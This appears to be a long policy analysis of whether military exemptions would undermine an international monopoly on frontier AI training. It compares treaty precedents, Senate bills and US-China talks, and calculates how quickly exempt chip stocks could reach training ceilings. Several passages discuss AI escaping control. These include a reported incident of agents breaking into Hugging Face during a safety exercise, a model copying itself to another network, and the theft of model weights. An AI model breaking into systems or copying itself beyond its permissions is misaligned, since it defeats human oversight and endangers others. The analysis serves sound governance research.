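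The treaty's members took 19 years to answer. On 1 December 2021, they voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, to adopt the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). It records their view that spraying these chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. It had 52 co-sponsors, according to the OPCW (2021), and Russia and China voted against it.

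The members narrowed the exception without amending the treaty, over the objection of Russia, which had used it. They did not rule that Russia had broken the convention in 2002. The United States led the effort partly because it suspected Russia and Iran of pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes, according to the American government's *Condition 10(C) Report*. An exception written for the police could thus be used to cover military research. An AI treaty with a loosely worded exception would need a much quicker way to correct it.

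### The American power to refuse inspectors

Congress's 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse any request to inspect a facility in the United States if the president decides that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The convention does not mention this power. The president may also reject individual inspectors, and no court may review that objection.

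A refusal could therefore be legal under US law and still break the treaty. The power is supposed to be "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", but the president would also be the first to judge whether it is.

An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a president had used the power at a secret site. The law requires a yearly report to Congress on inspections, but a refusal could go in the report's classified part. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the power has not faced its most serious test. It may still have had an effect, because a government that suspects an American site has less reason to request an inspection it expects the president to refuse. A government that wants to turn inspectors away from its own site can also cite the American law, even without a similar law of its own.

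The United States has a similar exclusion for nuclear inspections, but it obtained that one openly. An additional protocol is an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access than ordinary safeguards do. The US protocol lets the country exclude activities "with direct national security significance", along with associated places and information, according to the State Department's analysis of the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. The IAEA accepted the exclusion, so using it does not breach the agreement.

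Under a law Congress passed in 2006, the United States will neither allow inspections where the exclusion applies nor declare what is there. The law also restricts environmental sampling, in which inspectors test material such as dust or soil for traces of nuclear work. Sampling over a wide area must not give the IAEA access to anything of direct national security significance.

The exclusion extends to contractors. Under DFARS, the Pentagon's procurement rules, a contractor that has to report its activities under the protocol may notify the Pentagon official who manages its programme. The official then either works out how to give the IAEA access safely or writes a justification for keeping it out. In the running example, the contractor could have its premises closed to inspectors if the ministry, its customer, wrote such a justification.

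This exclusion has done limited harm because the United States accepted the extra inspections voluntarily and may keep nuclear weapons anyway, so inspectors were never going to establish that it had none. Most other states could not copy the clause, since the standard protocol for states without nuclear weapons allows managed access but has no national-security exclusion. The four other recognised nuclear-weapon states did not need the clause because they agreed to narrower protocols. The same clause would do far more damage under a development ban that bound everyone, because the excluded sites would be the most likely places for an exempt programme.

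### Declared laboratories and retained mines

The laboratories that make small amounts of nerve agent for protective work are probably the best example of restraint. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention receive a yearly report on the inspectors' work, such as OPCW (2022), which covers 2021.

The well-known accusations under the convention concern forbidden use or undeclared weapons, rather than a declared laboratory exceeding its limit. OPCW investigators found that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined the convention. Western governments accuse Russia of poisoning a former spy in Britain in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, which Russia denies. In 2021, 45 states formally questioned Russia, and the *Condition 10(C) Report* says Russia never gave a substantive answer.

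That is good evidence that states can keep a small protective stock without building an arsenal from it, but weaker evidence that the rules prevented cheating, because a government that wanted to cheat would presumably do it somewhere other than the one building that inspectors visit.

Stocks of training mines fell even without routine inspections or a fixed limit. By June 2021 states had destroyed 1,034,543 (88%) of the mines they first declared, according to Landmine Monitor. About 140,000 remained. The destroyed mines were not necessarily used in training, however. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that Angola got rid of its last 511 training mines because of the weather and their poor condition.

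Some states have kept thousands of mines that do not appear "absolutely necessary" for training, since they go unused. Bangladesh holds 12,050 and reported using none in 2024, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties, Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025). By 2021, seven states had never reported using any of their retained mines. These included Djibouti and Togo, which first declared theirs in 2003, and Sri Lanka, which in 2025 had one of the three largest retained stocks.

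The number of states that keep mines is uncertain. The official report lists 58, while ICBL-CMC counts 62. Only 79 of the 163 states that owed a report in 2025 had filed in time for the official count. The latest figure for Belarus, 4,489 mines, dates from 2023.

The excess probably has little military importance. Finland keeps the most mines, more than 15,000. By comparison, Poland, which was leaving the treaty in 2025, was considering a million mines for its eastern borders. The treaty's serious breaches also happened outside the training exception. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines for destroying ordinary stockpiles, and Ukraine still reports about 3.4 million mines. Social media posts by combatants indicate that Ukraine has laid mines during the war with Russia, though the scale is unclear. Ukraine says it is investigating.

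### Whales killed for science

In a dispute about whaling, a court examined whether a state's use of an exception was genuine. The international whaling convention allows a government to license its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and to set whatever limit on numbers it "thinks fit". Members adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. Japan objected, but withdrew its objection in 1986 and began a research programme in the Antarctic the next season. It killed more than 6,700 minke whales under that programme in 18 years. The successor programme, which began in 2005, had a target of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year.

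Australia sued Japan in 2010, and Japan argued that the exception covered its whaling programme. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice held that whether whaling is for science "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". The court asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and conduct were reasonable for Japan's stated aims. It did not need to determine what Japanese officials privately wanted. Officials could have other motives, but these could not justify killing more whales than the research required.

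Japan passed the first part of this test and failed the second. Its new programme's target for minke whales was roughly double that of the earlier programme, although the two programmes had much the same aims. Japan showed no sign of having studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. Catches fell from 853 minke whales in the first season to 103 in 2012–13, and Japan maintained that the smaller catches could still give meaningful results, which made its target of 850 hard to explain. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales and produced two peer-reviewed papers, neither related to its objectives. The court ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four and ordered it to revoke the permits.

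Gogarty and Lawrence (2017) think the court was too cautious, because it measured the programme only against Japan's own objectives and did not say what counts as scientific research. A government could respond to such a ruling by writing better objectives. Japan started a new Antarctic programme in 2015 with a target of 333 minke whales a year. In 2019 it left the whaling convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

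The court's method would suit a protective clause in an AI treaty fairly well. If a ministry said it needed a run of 10^25 FLOP to test its monitoring tools, judges could ask why a smaller run would not be enough and whether the ministry had tried existing models, without ruling on its motives. But they would need the figures. The judges in the whaling case could compare Japan's targets with its catches because the whaling convention required Japan to report its permits and submit its plans for scientific review. A classified training run would leave no such public record. Also, Australia could sue only because both countries had already accepted the court's jurisdiction, and the case lasted almost four years, far longer than the ministry's run would take.

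### Military emissions

Climate agreements show what can happen after states abolish a military exemption, although they do not ban anything that armies do. In 1997 American negotiators won what The Conversation calls a "blanket military exemption" from the Kyoto accord. The 2015 Paris Agreement removed it but left the reporting of military emissions voluntary.

Many governments still report little about their military emissions. Industrialised countries file detailed emissions inventories each year, but can choose whether to include military fuel use. CEOBS's *Accounting for the Uncounted* (2025) rated only six countries even "fair" for the accessibility of military data in the inventories submitted in 2025. Because official data is lacking, CEOBS can only estimate the armed forces' share of global emissions, which it puts at 5.5%.

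Researchers can still measure some of the gap. The Military Emissions Gap's *View your government's military emissions data* compares a government's reported military emissions with an estimate of its military's carbon footprint, and calls the gap "significant" if the true figure is probably more than five times higher than the reported one. Such estimates are possible because much is known about military spending and fuel use. Outsiders would know less about secret AI training runs. If an AI treaty dropped a military exemption but let each defence ministry choose what to report, other states might not notice much difference.

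### Which features went with restraint?

| Exception | Limit | Outside check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological defence | Purpose | None | A hidden Soviet weapons programme; disputed American projects |
| Protective chemical laboratories | One tonne per state | Inspectors | Known accusations concern other conduct |
| Chemicals for law enforcement | Purpose | A vote of the members | Disputed use in 2002; members narrowed the exception in 2021 |
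| Mines for training | "Absolutely necessary" | Yearly reports, often missing | Large reductions; some stocks unused |
| Whaling for science | Whatever the government "thinks fit" | Scientific review, then a court | Excessive targets; permits revoked |
| Military emissions | No exemption since 2015 | Voluntary reports | Patchy data |

Exceptions with a fixed numerical limit and inspections have the best record. Where inspection wasn't possible, published figures helped. Campaigners could use them to embarrass states that kept large stocks of mines, and judges could use them to test Japan's claim that its whaling was for research. It also mattered whether someone other than the state concerned could rule on the exception. The International Court of Justice could rule on whaling, and the OPCW's members could rule on exceptions to the chemical weapons ban, whereas the American biodefence projects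 were only debated in the press.

Other explanations fit the same record. States may have kept to the chemical limits because they had little use for nerve gas, and they may have reduced their training mines because the mines were old. If so, the limits on these exceptions were easy to respect. A defence ministry that expected a frontier model to determine the outcome of the next war would be much more tempted to exceed them.

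These cases are also few and not a fair sample. The disputes became famous because a journalist exposed a programme, people died or a government sued, while ordinary compliance attracts less attention and successful cheating attracts none. The evidence for combining a fixed number with inspection comes from one treaty, about a weapon many armies already no longer wanted.

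## Would states agree to bind their own armed forces?

The most powerful states probably would not agree to this today. The American and Chinese governments both want frontier AI for their armed forces, and states have rarely given up a weapon they thought they needed. AI might be an exception, because a system nobody can control would endanger the state that built it. A government that believed this would have less reason to want an exemption.

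### Where armies get their models

Defence ministries and intelligence agencies do not appear to have trained any frontier models themselves. They rely on private companies, which lead in making both the chips and the models, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025). Google, Meta and OpenAI once prohibited military use of their models but have dropped that restriction, so smaller states can license models they could not afford to build. The Pentagon's own projects have focused on narrower systems, such as Project Maven, which recognises targets in surveillance data.

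China's policy of "military-civil fusion" ties its civilian AI industry to its armed forces, and its laws require companies to cooperate with state security agencies on request. Mishra and colleagues report that researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations.

A ban on company training would affect armed forces even if they were exempt, because the companies that supply their models could no longer make better ones. To get better models, an exempt ministry would have to hire those companies as contractors or recruit their engineers. Most armed forces have no frontier training programme to lose, so an exemption would preserve their option to start one later.

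A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, shows why a ministry might want that option. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that it would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

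The talks failed, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, which let him bar its products from Pentagon contracts. In August, a federal court in California rejected the designation under one statute and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one.

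The government showed the appeals court that Claude had declined some requests from an agency's researchers. Anthropic had also objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The judges found this fear reasonable and did not require evidence that Anthropic meant harm (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). They also counted it against Anthropic that the company had trained the model and could in theory change it through updates.

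The same could be said of almost any model from an outside developer. The Pentagon can at least replace Anthropic with another American company, and it signed similar contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025. An international monopoly would make the problem worse, because the Pentagon's only supplier of new frontier models would be a body that China might help to govern. If the Pentagon considers an American company's power to change a model a security risk, it must consider a foreign government's share in that power a larger one.

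The dispute may not be over. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials have asked the court to reconsider, and that their brief cites the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

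### What governments say they want

President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States would keep its lead over China, Roll Call reports. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he made much the same remark on 20 November, a day after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that America's best defence against attacks using Chinese models was for its own laboratories to stay at the frontier. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September.

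Trump has also begun to talk about limits. He said after Shenzhen that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The US and China agreed in September to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Its aims are modest. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and they have agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

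The most relevant result so far is an understanding on military AI. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

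Even a strict version of this promise would not limit training. An army could train a model of any size and comply by having an officer approve each major operation. Bessent said the promise had "nothing to do with competition".

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that he sees China as behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. A development ban would require China to stop trying to catch up.

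Other governments have mostly published principles for responsible military use of AI. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2022 British strategy, a 2024 Indian framework, and a 2022 paper presented at the United Nations in which China called for safe and controllable military AI. None of the three documents caps the size of a training run. Mishra and colleagues also find no global agreement on military AI.

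### Two bills on the Pentagon's AI

Two bills in the U.S. Senate would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI, but neither would limit the training of frontier models. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in June. It would bar the Pentagon from letting AI select nuclear targets or launch nuclear weapons, and would restrict AI surveillance of people in the United States. Autonomous weapons are the only technology whose development it would restrict, with exceptions for systems such as those that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks. Congress could approve a weapon outside these exceptions by passing a joint resolution that names it, and the approval would expire after three years.

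The bill mentions training mainly in its rules for contractors. A company that supplies a frontier model would have to report theft of the model's weights within 72 hours and dangerous new behaviour within seven days. Reportable behaviour includes "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems", which is close to what supporters of a ban fear most. The Pentagon would have to tell the congressional armed services committees about such incidents, including those it discovered itself. If a model the Pentagon had trained in-house tried to copy itself to another network, the Pentagon would have to tell Congress, but the training would have been lawful.

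Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March, covers autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and nuclear launch. Her office said in a release (2026) that its safeguards would apply from development and testing onwards, but they cover only those three uses and would not cap a general-purpose model. The Secretary of Defense could also issue a written waiver of the limits on autonomous weapons, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, an apparently automated summary.

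Senator Slotkin presents her bill as compatible with competition, and her office says "we must win the AI race against China". She said in June that some of her text was already in the draft of the annual defence bill, which she took as a sign of support from both parties, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Gillibrand's bill had no co-sponsors when she announced it, and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defence bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). Senators who want to restrain the Pentagon have so far tried to control how it uses powerful models, assuming that it will have them.

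### Weapons that states gave up, and some they kept

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. He gave up even the right to retaliate with such weapons and kept only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. The United States had destroyed its stocks by 1973. Nixon acted before a treaty required it and without asking for inspections of the Soviet Union.

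President Nixon could renounce biological weapons in 1969 without giving up much military power. The weapons acted slowly, their effects depended on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They were also cheap, so their spread would help weaker states more than the United States. Frontier AI is expensive to develop and the United States leads in it, so an American president would have much less reason to renounce it.

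Chemical weapons took longer, and the American government initially wanted an exemption. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush offered to destroy 98% of the country's stock within eight years of a treaty, but to keep the other 2% until every state able to make chemical weapons had joined. Other governments disliked a rule that would let the United States keep what they had to give up. Bush dropped the condition in May 1991, a few months after winning the Gulf War without chemical weapons, and the convention of 1993 allows no such reserve. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared stock, which was also the last of the 72,304 tonnes that the convention's members had declared. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have never become members.

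The nuclear powers have refused to make a similar promise. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all its members. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations or has joined since. The United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join, because they rely on nuclear weapons to deter attack.

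Some states have also withdrawn from a treaty that bound their armed forces. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Convention, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, when a land war with Russia seemed much less likely. The five governments gave the six months' notice that the treaty requires. Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a state at war complete its withdrawal.

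An AI ban could face the same problem. A ministry that saw little use for frontier training when its government signed the treaty might consider it very useful ten years later, especially if a hostile neighbour had not joined.

### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for an international monopoly on a dangerous technology is the 1946 American plan for atomic energy. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, though it had only about nine by the middle of that year. The United Nations had set up a commission in January to propose international controls.

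The American proposal began as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which a group of advisers including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department. They thought inspection alone would fail because a plant that produces fuel for power stations can also produce material for bombs. If every country had such plants, inspectors would have to guess what each government intended. The report proposed giving all the dangerous work to an international Atomic Development Authority. A secret national enrichment plant would then be illegal whatever its purpose, and inspectors would only have to find it. Supporters of an AI monopoly can make the same argument about large training runs.

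The Authority would have controlled the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards, owned or managed every plant able to make bomb material, and been the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives. National programmes could have kept less dangerous work under licence, such as making radioactive isotopes for medicine. The report also proposed spreading the Authority's plants among several countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would not gain a decisive lead.

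The plan gave no country's military a permanent exemption, but the United States would have kept its bombs for some time. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, told the commission in June 1946 that the inspections and punishments had to be working before the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the Authority its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. He set no date for this. In July, while the talks continued, the American military tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

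Baruch also insisted that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a violation, even though the Soviet Union could veto decisions of the UN Security Council.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order five days after Baruch's speech. States would first ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own law, and negotiations on international control would follow. The United States would have had to give up its whole arsenal immediately and trust Soviet courts to police a Soviet weapons programme.

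The Soviet government had several reasons to refuse Baruch's version. The United States would have remained the only atomic power for an unknown period, while the Soviet Union opened its territory to surveys and gave up its own attempt to build a bomb. Most members of the Authority would probably have been friendly to the United States, and the Authority would have controlled an energy source that Soviet planners expected to need. Inspectors might also have discovered Soviet military sites. Stalin had made a bomb an urgent priority in August 1945, and many historians doubt that he would have accepted any plan that stopped the work.

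The commission approved the main American proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

A treaty on AI would raise the same question of who gives up what, and when. Scher and colleagues' draft exempts existing models, so the United States would keep whatever lead it had when the ban began. China could object, as the Soviet Union did, that the plan made its inferior position permanent. China would have weaker grounds for objecting, since Chinese companies already have models not far behind the American ones. It could also veto larger training runs, whereas Baruch wanted to limit the Soviet veto.

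### When do states bind themselves?

These cases suggest that states bind themselves when a weapon has little military value, when they can verify that others comply, or when everyone has the same duties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 helps to distinguish between these explanations. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. They destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

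| Case | Military value | Verification | Same duties for all | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American germ weapons, 1969 | Low | None | No, one state acted alone | Programme ended |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Low for most members | Strong | Yes | Declared stocks destroyed |
| INF Treaty | High | Strong | Yes, for two states | Missiles destroyed; treaty ended in 2019 |
| Mine Ban Convention, Russia's neighbours | Low at first, then higher | Weak | Yes, but Russia stayed out | Joined, then left |
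| 2017 nuclear ban | High | Partly left to later agreement | Yes | Nuclear powers refused |
| Baruch Plan | High | Strong | Only at the end | Soviet Union refused |

Low military value best explains why states give up weapons. It accounts for why Nixon did not need inspections to close the American germ weapons programme and why Finland changed its mind about mines. But the explanation is partly circular, because the clearest sign that a government does not value a weapon is that it gives the weapon up. Governments can also value the same weapon differently: the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ programme after the American one closed.

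The Baruch Plan offered more inspection than almost any later treaty, but the Soviet Union rejected it, partly because of the inspections. The INF Treaty is better evidence that verification can help states agree, since both sides valued the missiles and probably would not have destroyed them on trust. But both sides kept other nuclear missiles that could reach many of the same targets. An army under an AI ban would be in a similar position if the treaty let it keep its existing models.

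The nuclear powers did not join the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which sets equal duties for all its members, yet nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose duties are openly unequal. Unequal terms can still cause disputes between rivals, as with the American plan to keep 2% of its chemical weapons stockpile or the order of steps in the Baruch Plan.

Frontier AI currently looks more like the atomic bomb in 1946 than germ weapons in 1969, because the leading governments expect it to be extremely valuable and nobody has yet tested the proposed verification methods on a rival's secret data centres. However, the comparison rests on a handful of famous cases, and in all of them governments could expect to control their own weapons, which may not be true of frontier AI.

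### Would fear of losing control change the answer?

Supporters of a ban think superintelligence differs from earlier weapons because it would probably kill the people who built it. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a government that understood this would want to join a treaty and help enforce it, out of fear for its own survival. If so, an exemption for its army would be worthless to it, because a machine that nobody can control, unlike a secret stock of nerve gas, would add to the danger without giving the state an advantage over its enemies.

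Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a reckless state might still try to build superintelligence if its leaders saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance that everyone would die. At those odds, building is a good bet for a leader who thinks the disaster would be less than 19 times as bad as success would be good. If the leader put the chance of disaster at 50%, building would be a bad bet if the disaster would be at all worse than success would be good. Yudkowsky and Soares think the true risk is far higher than 5%. To deter leaders who still disagree, they rely on a coalition of major powers that would threaten to use force against anyone who built superintelligence.

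Nixon's decision offers some support. When he renounced germ weapons, he said that they had "potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. But the military hardly needed them, so his decision does not show that fear alone would have been enough. The Soviet government could see the same danger and went ahead with its own germ weapons program.

Fear of catastrophe did not persuade states to accept the Baruch Plan, even though Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose between world peace and world destruction. An atomic bomb explodes only when someone sets it off, so each government could believe that its own bombs were safe. A superintelligence that its makers could not control would be dangerous even in their own hands, but governments and AI researchers disagree about whether its makers could control it.

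Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, sees the same difference from earlier weapons but is more doubtful about the politics. He says AI does not yet have the reputation for danger that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons have. The expected rewards are also much larger than in earlier bans. He estimates that the market for ozone-depleting chemicals was worth around $10 billion when states agreed to restrict them, and compares this with the $4 trillion stock market value of the chipmaker Nvidia. The two figures measure different things, but the difference in scale is real. Scher also calls verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points, so even a frightened government might doubt that a rival had stopped.

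The leaders who would have to fear superintelligence do not fear it consistently. According to VOA, Trump said in Shenzhen that people have to be careful with it, but also called it "almost completely good". In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Such incidents have made the danger less abstract. The planned warning channel between the United States and China is meant for them, but it would not require either army to give anything up.

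A defence ministry could also fear superintelligence and still ask for an exemption. Nobody knows how capable a model must be before it escapes control. Scher compares continued development to driving towards a cliff in fog, so he wants a ceiling well below the point of known danger. But a ministry that wants to train a model just above that ceiling can reply that its model is nowhere near superintelligence, and it may well be right.

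## Could a military exemption defeat an international monopoly?

A military exemption could defeat an international monopoly if a leading AI power held it and rivals could not see how much training it covered. The same exemption would do much less damage in a country with few chips and few AI engineers. The argument against exemptions has four premises:

- An exempt agency could train models at or near the frontier.
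- Other states would find out, or would suspect it.
- They would respond with programmes of their own.
- The benefits of a monopoly depend on nobody else training frontier models.

If all four are true, one member's exemption is enough to restart the race that the monopoly was supposed to end. Opponents of exemptions also argue that a model its makers cannot control is dangerous no matter who trained it, an argument that does not depend on rivals.

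### Could an exempt agency reach the frontier?

The chips are the easiest part to check. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100, and a training run achieves 40% of this because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Each chip then performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Ten thousand chips together perform 4 × 10^18 per second, so they reach 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A ministry with 100,000 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in the same time.

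The table applies the same assumptions to other stocks of chips. These assumptions are more cautious than those in the earlier example, where 5,000 chips needed a little over three weeks to reach 10^25.

| Exempt chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 5,000 | 6 days | 58 days | 19 months |
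| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The number of chips an army could safely keep therefore depends heavily on the ceiling. One chip performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. To be sure that an exempt stock could not cross the ceiling within a year, negotiators could allow about 8,000 chips under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, 800 under 10^25, or 80 under 10^24, which few defence ministries would consider a substantial exemption.

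The stock could also be dangerous while remaining a tiny share of the world's chips. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. *The Closing Window* estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and 10,000 is about one in 2,000 of the frontier AI chips that exist. Many governments could afford 10,000 chips. At the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million and 100,000 about $3.1 billion, excluding buildings and electricity.

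The calculation leaves out several things, some of which would help an exempt programme. Better algorithms reduce the computation a developer needs each year, by a factor of 3 to 60 according to estimates cited in *The Closing Window*. Even at the lowest rate, 10,000 chips could do two years from now what 90,000 can do today. A ban on AI research would slow this progress, but an exempt laboratory might continue the research in secret.

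The calculation omits other factors that would hold a ministry back. It covers one successful run, but a developer also uses computation for experiments and failed runs. The ministry would also need good training data and people who know how to use it. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, and defence ministries employ few of them.

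A ministry could obtain a finished model instead of training its own. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window*. They fit on a portable drive, and a few chips are enough to run such a model. The international developer would employ citizens of its member states, and an employee might copy its best model for an intelligence agency at home. A member government might also demand a copy as a condition of its support.

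The premise is therefore plausible for the United States and China, since both have companies whose engineers they could hire. Most other governments could buy the chips but would struggle to find the staff.

### Would rivals know, and would they respond?

If the exemption were in a published law, other governments would know that the army was allowed to train frontier models, but they would find it much harder to establish whether it was doing so. *The Closing Window* observes that states need to verify the absence of government AI research programmes whether or not any exist, and that a state unwilling to admit inspectors to its military data centres may not admit them to classified research either. An army that never used its exemption would therefore have trouble proving that it hadn't.

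Suspicion would be strong even without an exemption. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predict that a moratorium without verification would fail because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own.

Some signs of a large programme would be visible. *The Closing Window* suggests there are so few leading researchers that others might notice if a government recruited many of them. Visibility could also calm rivals, because a government that can see that an exempt programme is small and mediocre has less reason to respond than one that has to guess. An open exemption with a verified limit might therefore cause less alarm than a secret one.

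Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that armed forces would observe a moratorium, because they want the capabilities it would forbid, such as hacking. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. A government that reasoned this way would probably match a rival's exempt programme as soon as it suspected one existed.

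Most governments could not match an exempt military programme, and many would not try. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, yet only four others have them today. But an AI monopoly is more fragile, because it could fail if just two states raced each other. If the United States or China ran an exempt programme and the other copied it, they would be back in much the same race, with defence ministries in charge instead of companies.

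Removing the exemption would not guarantee restraint either, since the Soviet germ weapons programme grew even after the American one had closed.

### What would the monopoly lose?

Only some of the benefits of an international monopoly require that nobody else trains frontier AI. For people who fear superintelligence, the main benefit is time. An international developer that got a worrying test result could stop for a year to investigate, provided nobody would overtake it in that year. If an exempt American or Chinese programme were six months behind, member governments would start asking the developer to hurry well before the year was over.

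A military exemption would do less damage to the monopoly's other benefits. The developer could still share a medical model with poor countries even if an army secretly trained a different model. The monopoly would still limit how many organisations held dangerous models that a terrorist group might steal, although each exempt programme would add one.

The argument about losing control does not depend on any of this. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that accidentally loses control of its AI endangers every other state. Yudkowsky's 2023 essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* calls for a ceiling on training compute with "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries". He was willing to consider one exception, for AI trained only on biology problems and not on internet text, but would drop it if it complicated matters.

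Each extra programme adds another chance of an accident. Suppose, for illustration, that each programme has an independent 5% chance of losing control of a model. With three programmes, the chance that at least one loses control is about 14%. The extra programmes would add less risk if all three used the same flawed methods, because they might then fail together or not at all.

An exempt ministry would also decide how much risk to impose on everyone else. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what chance of this would be acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. A military laboratory would have to make a similar judgement about its model, probably in secret and under pressure from a rival.

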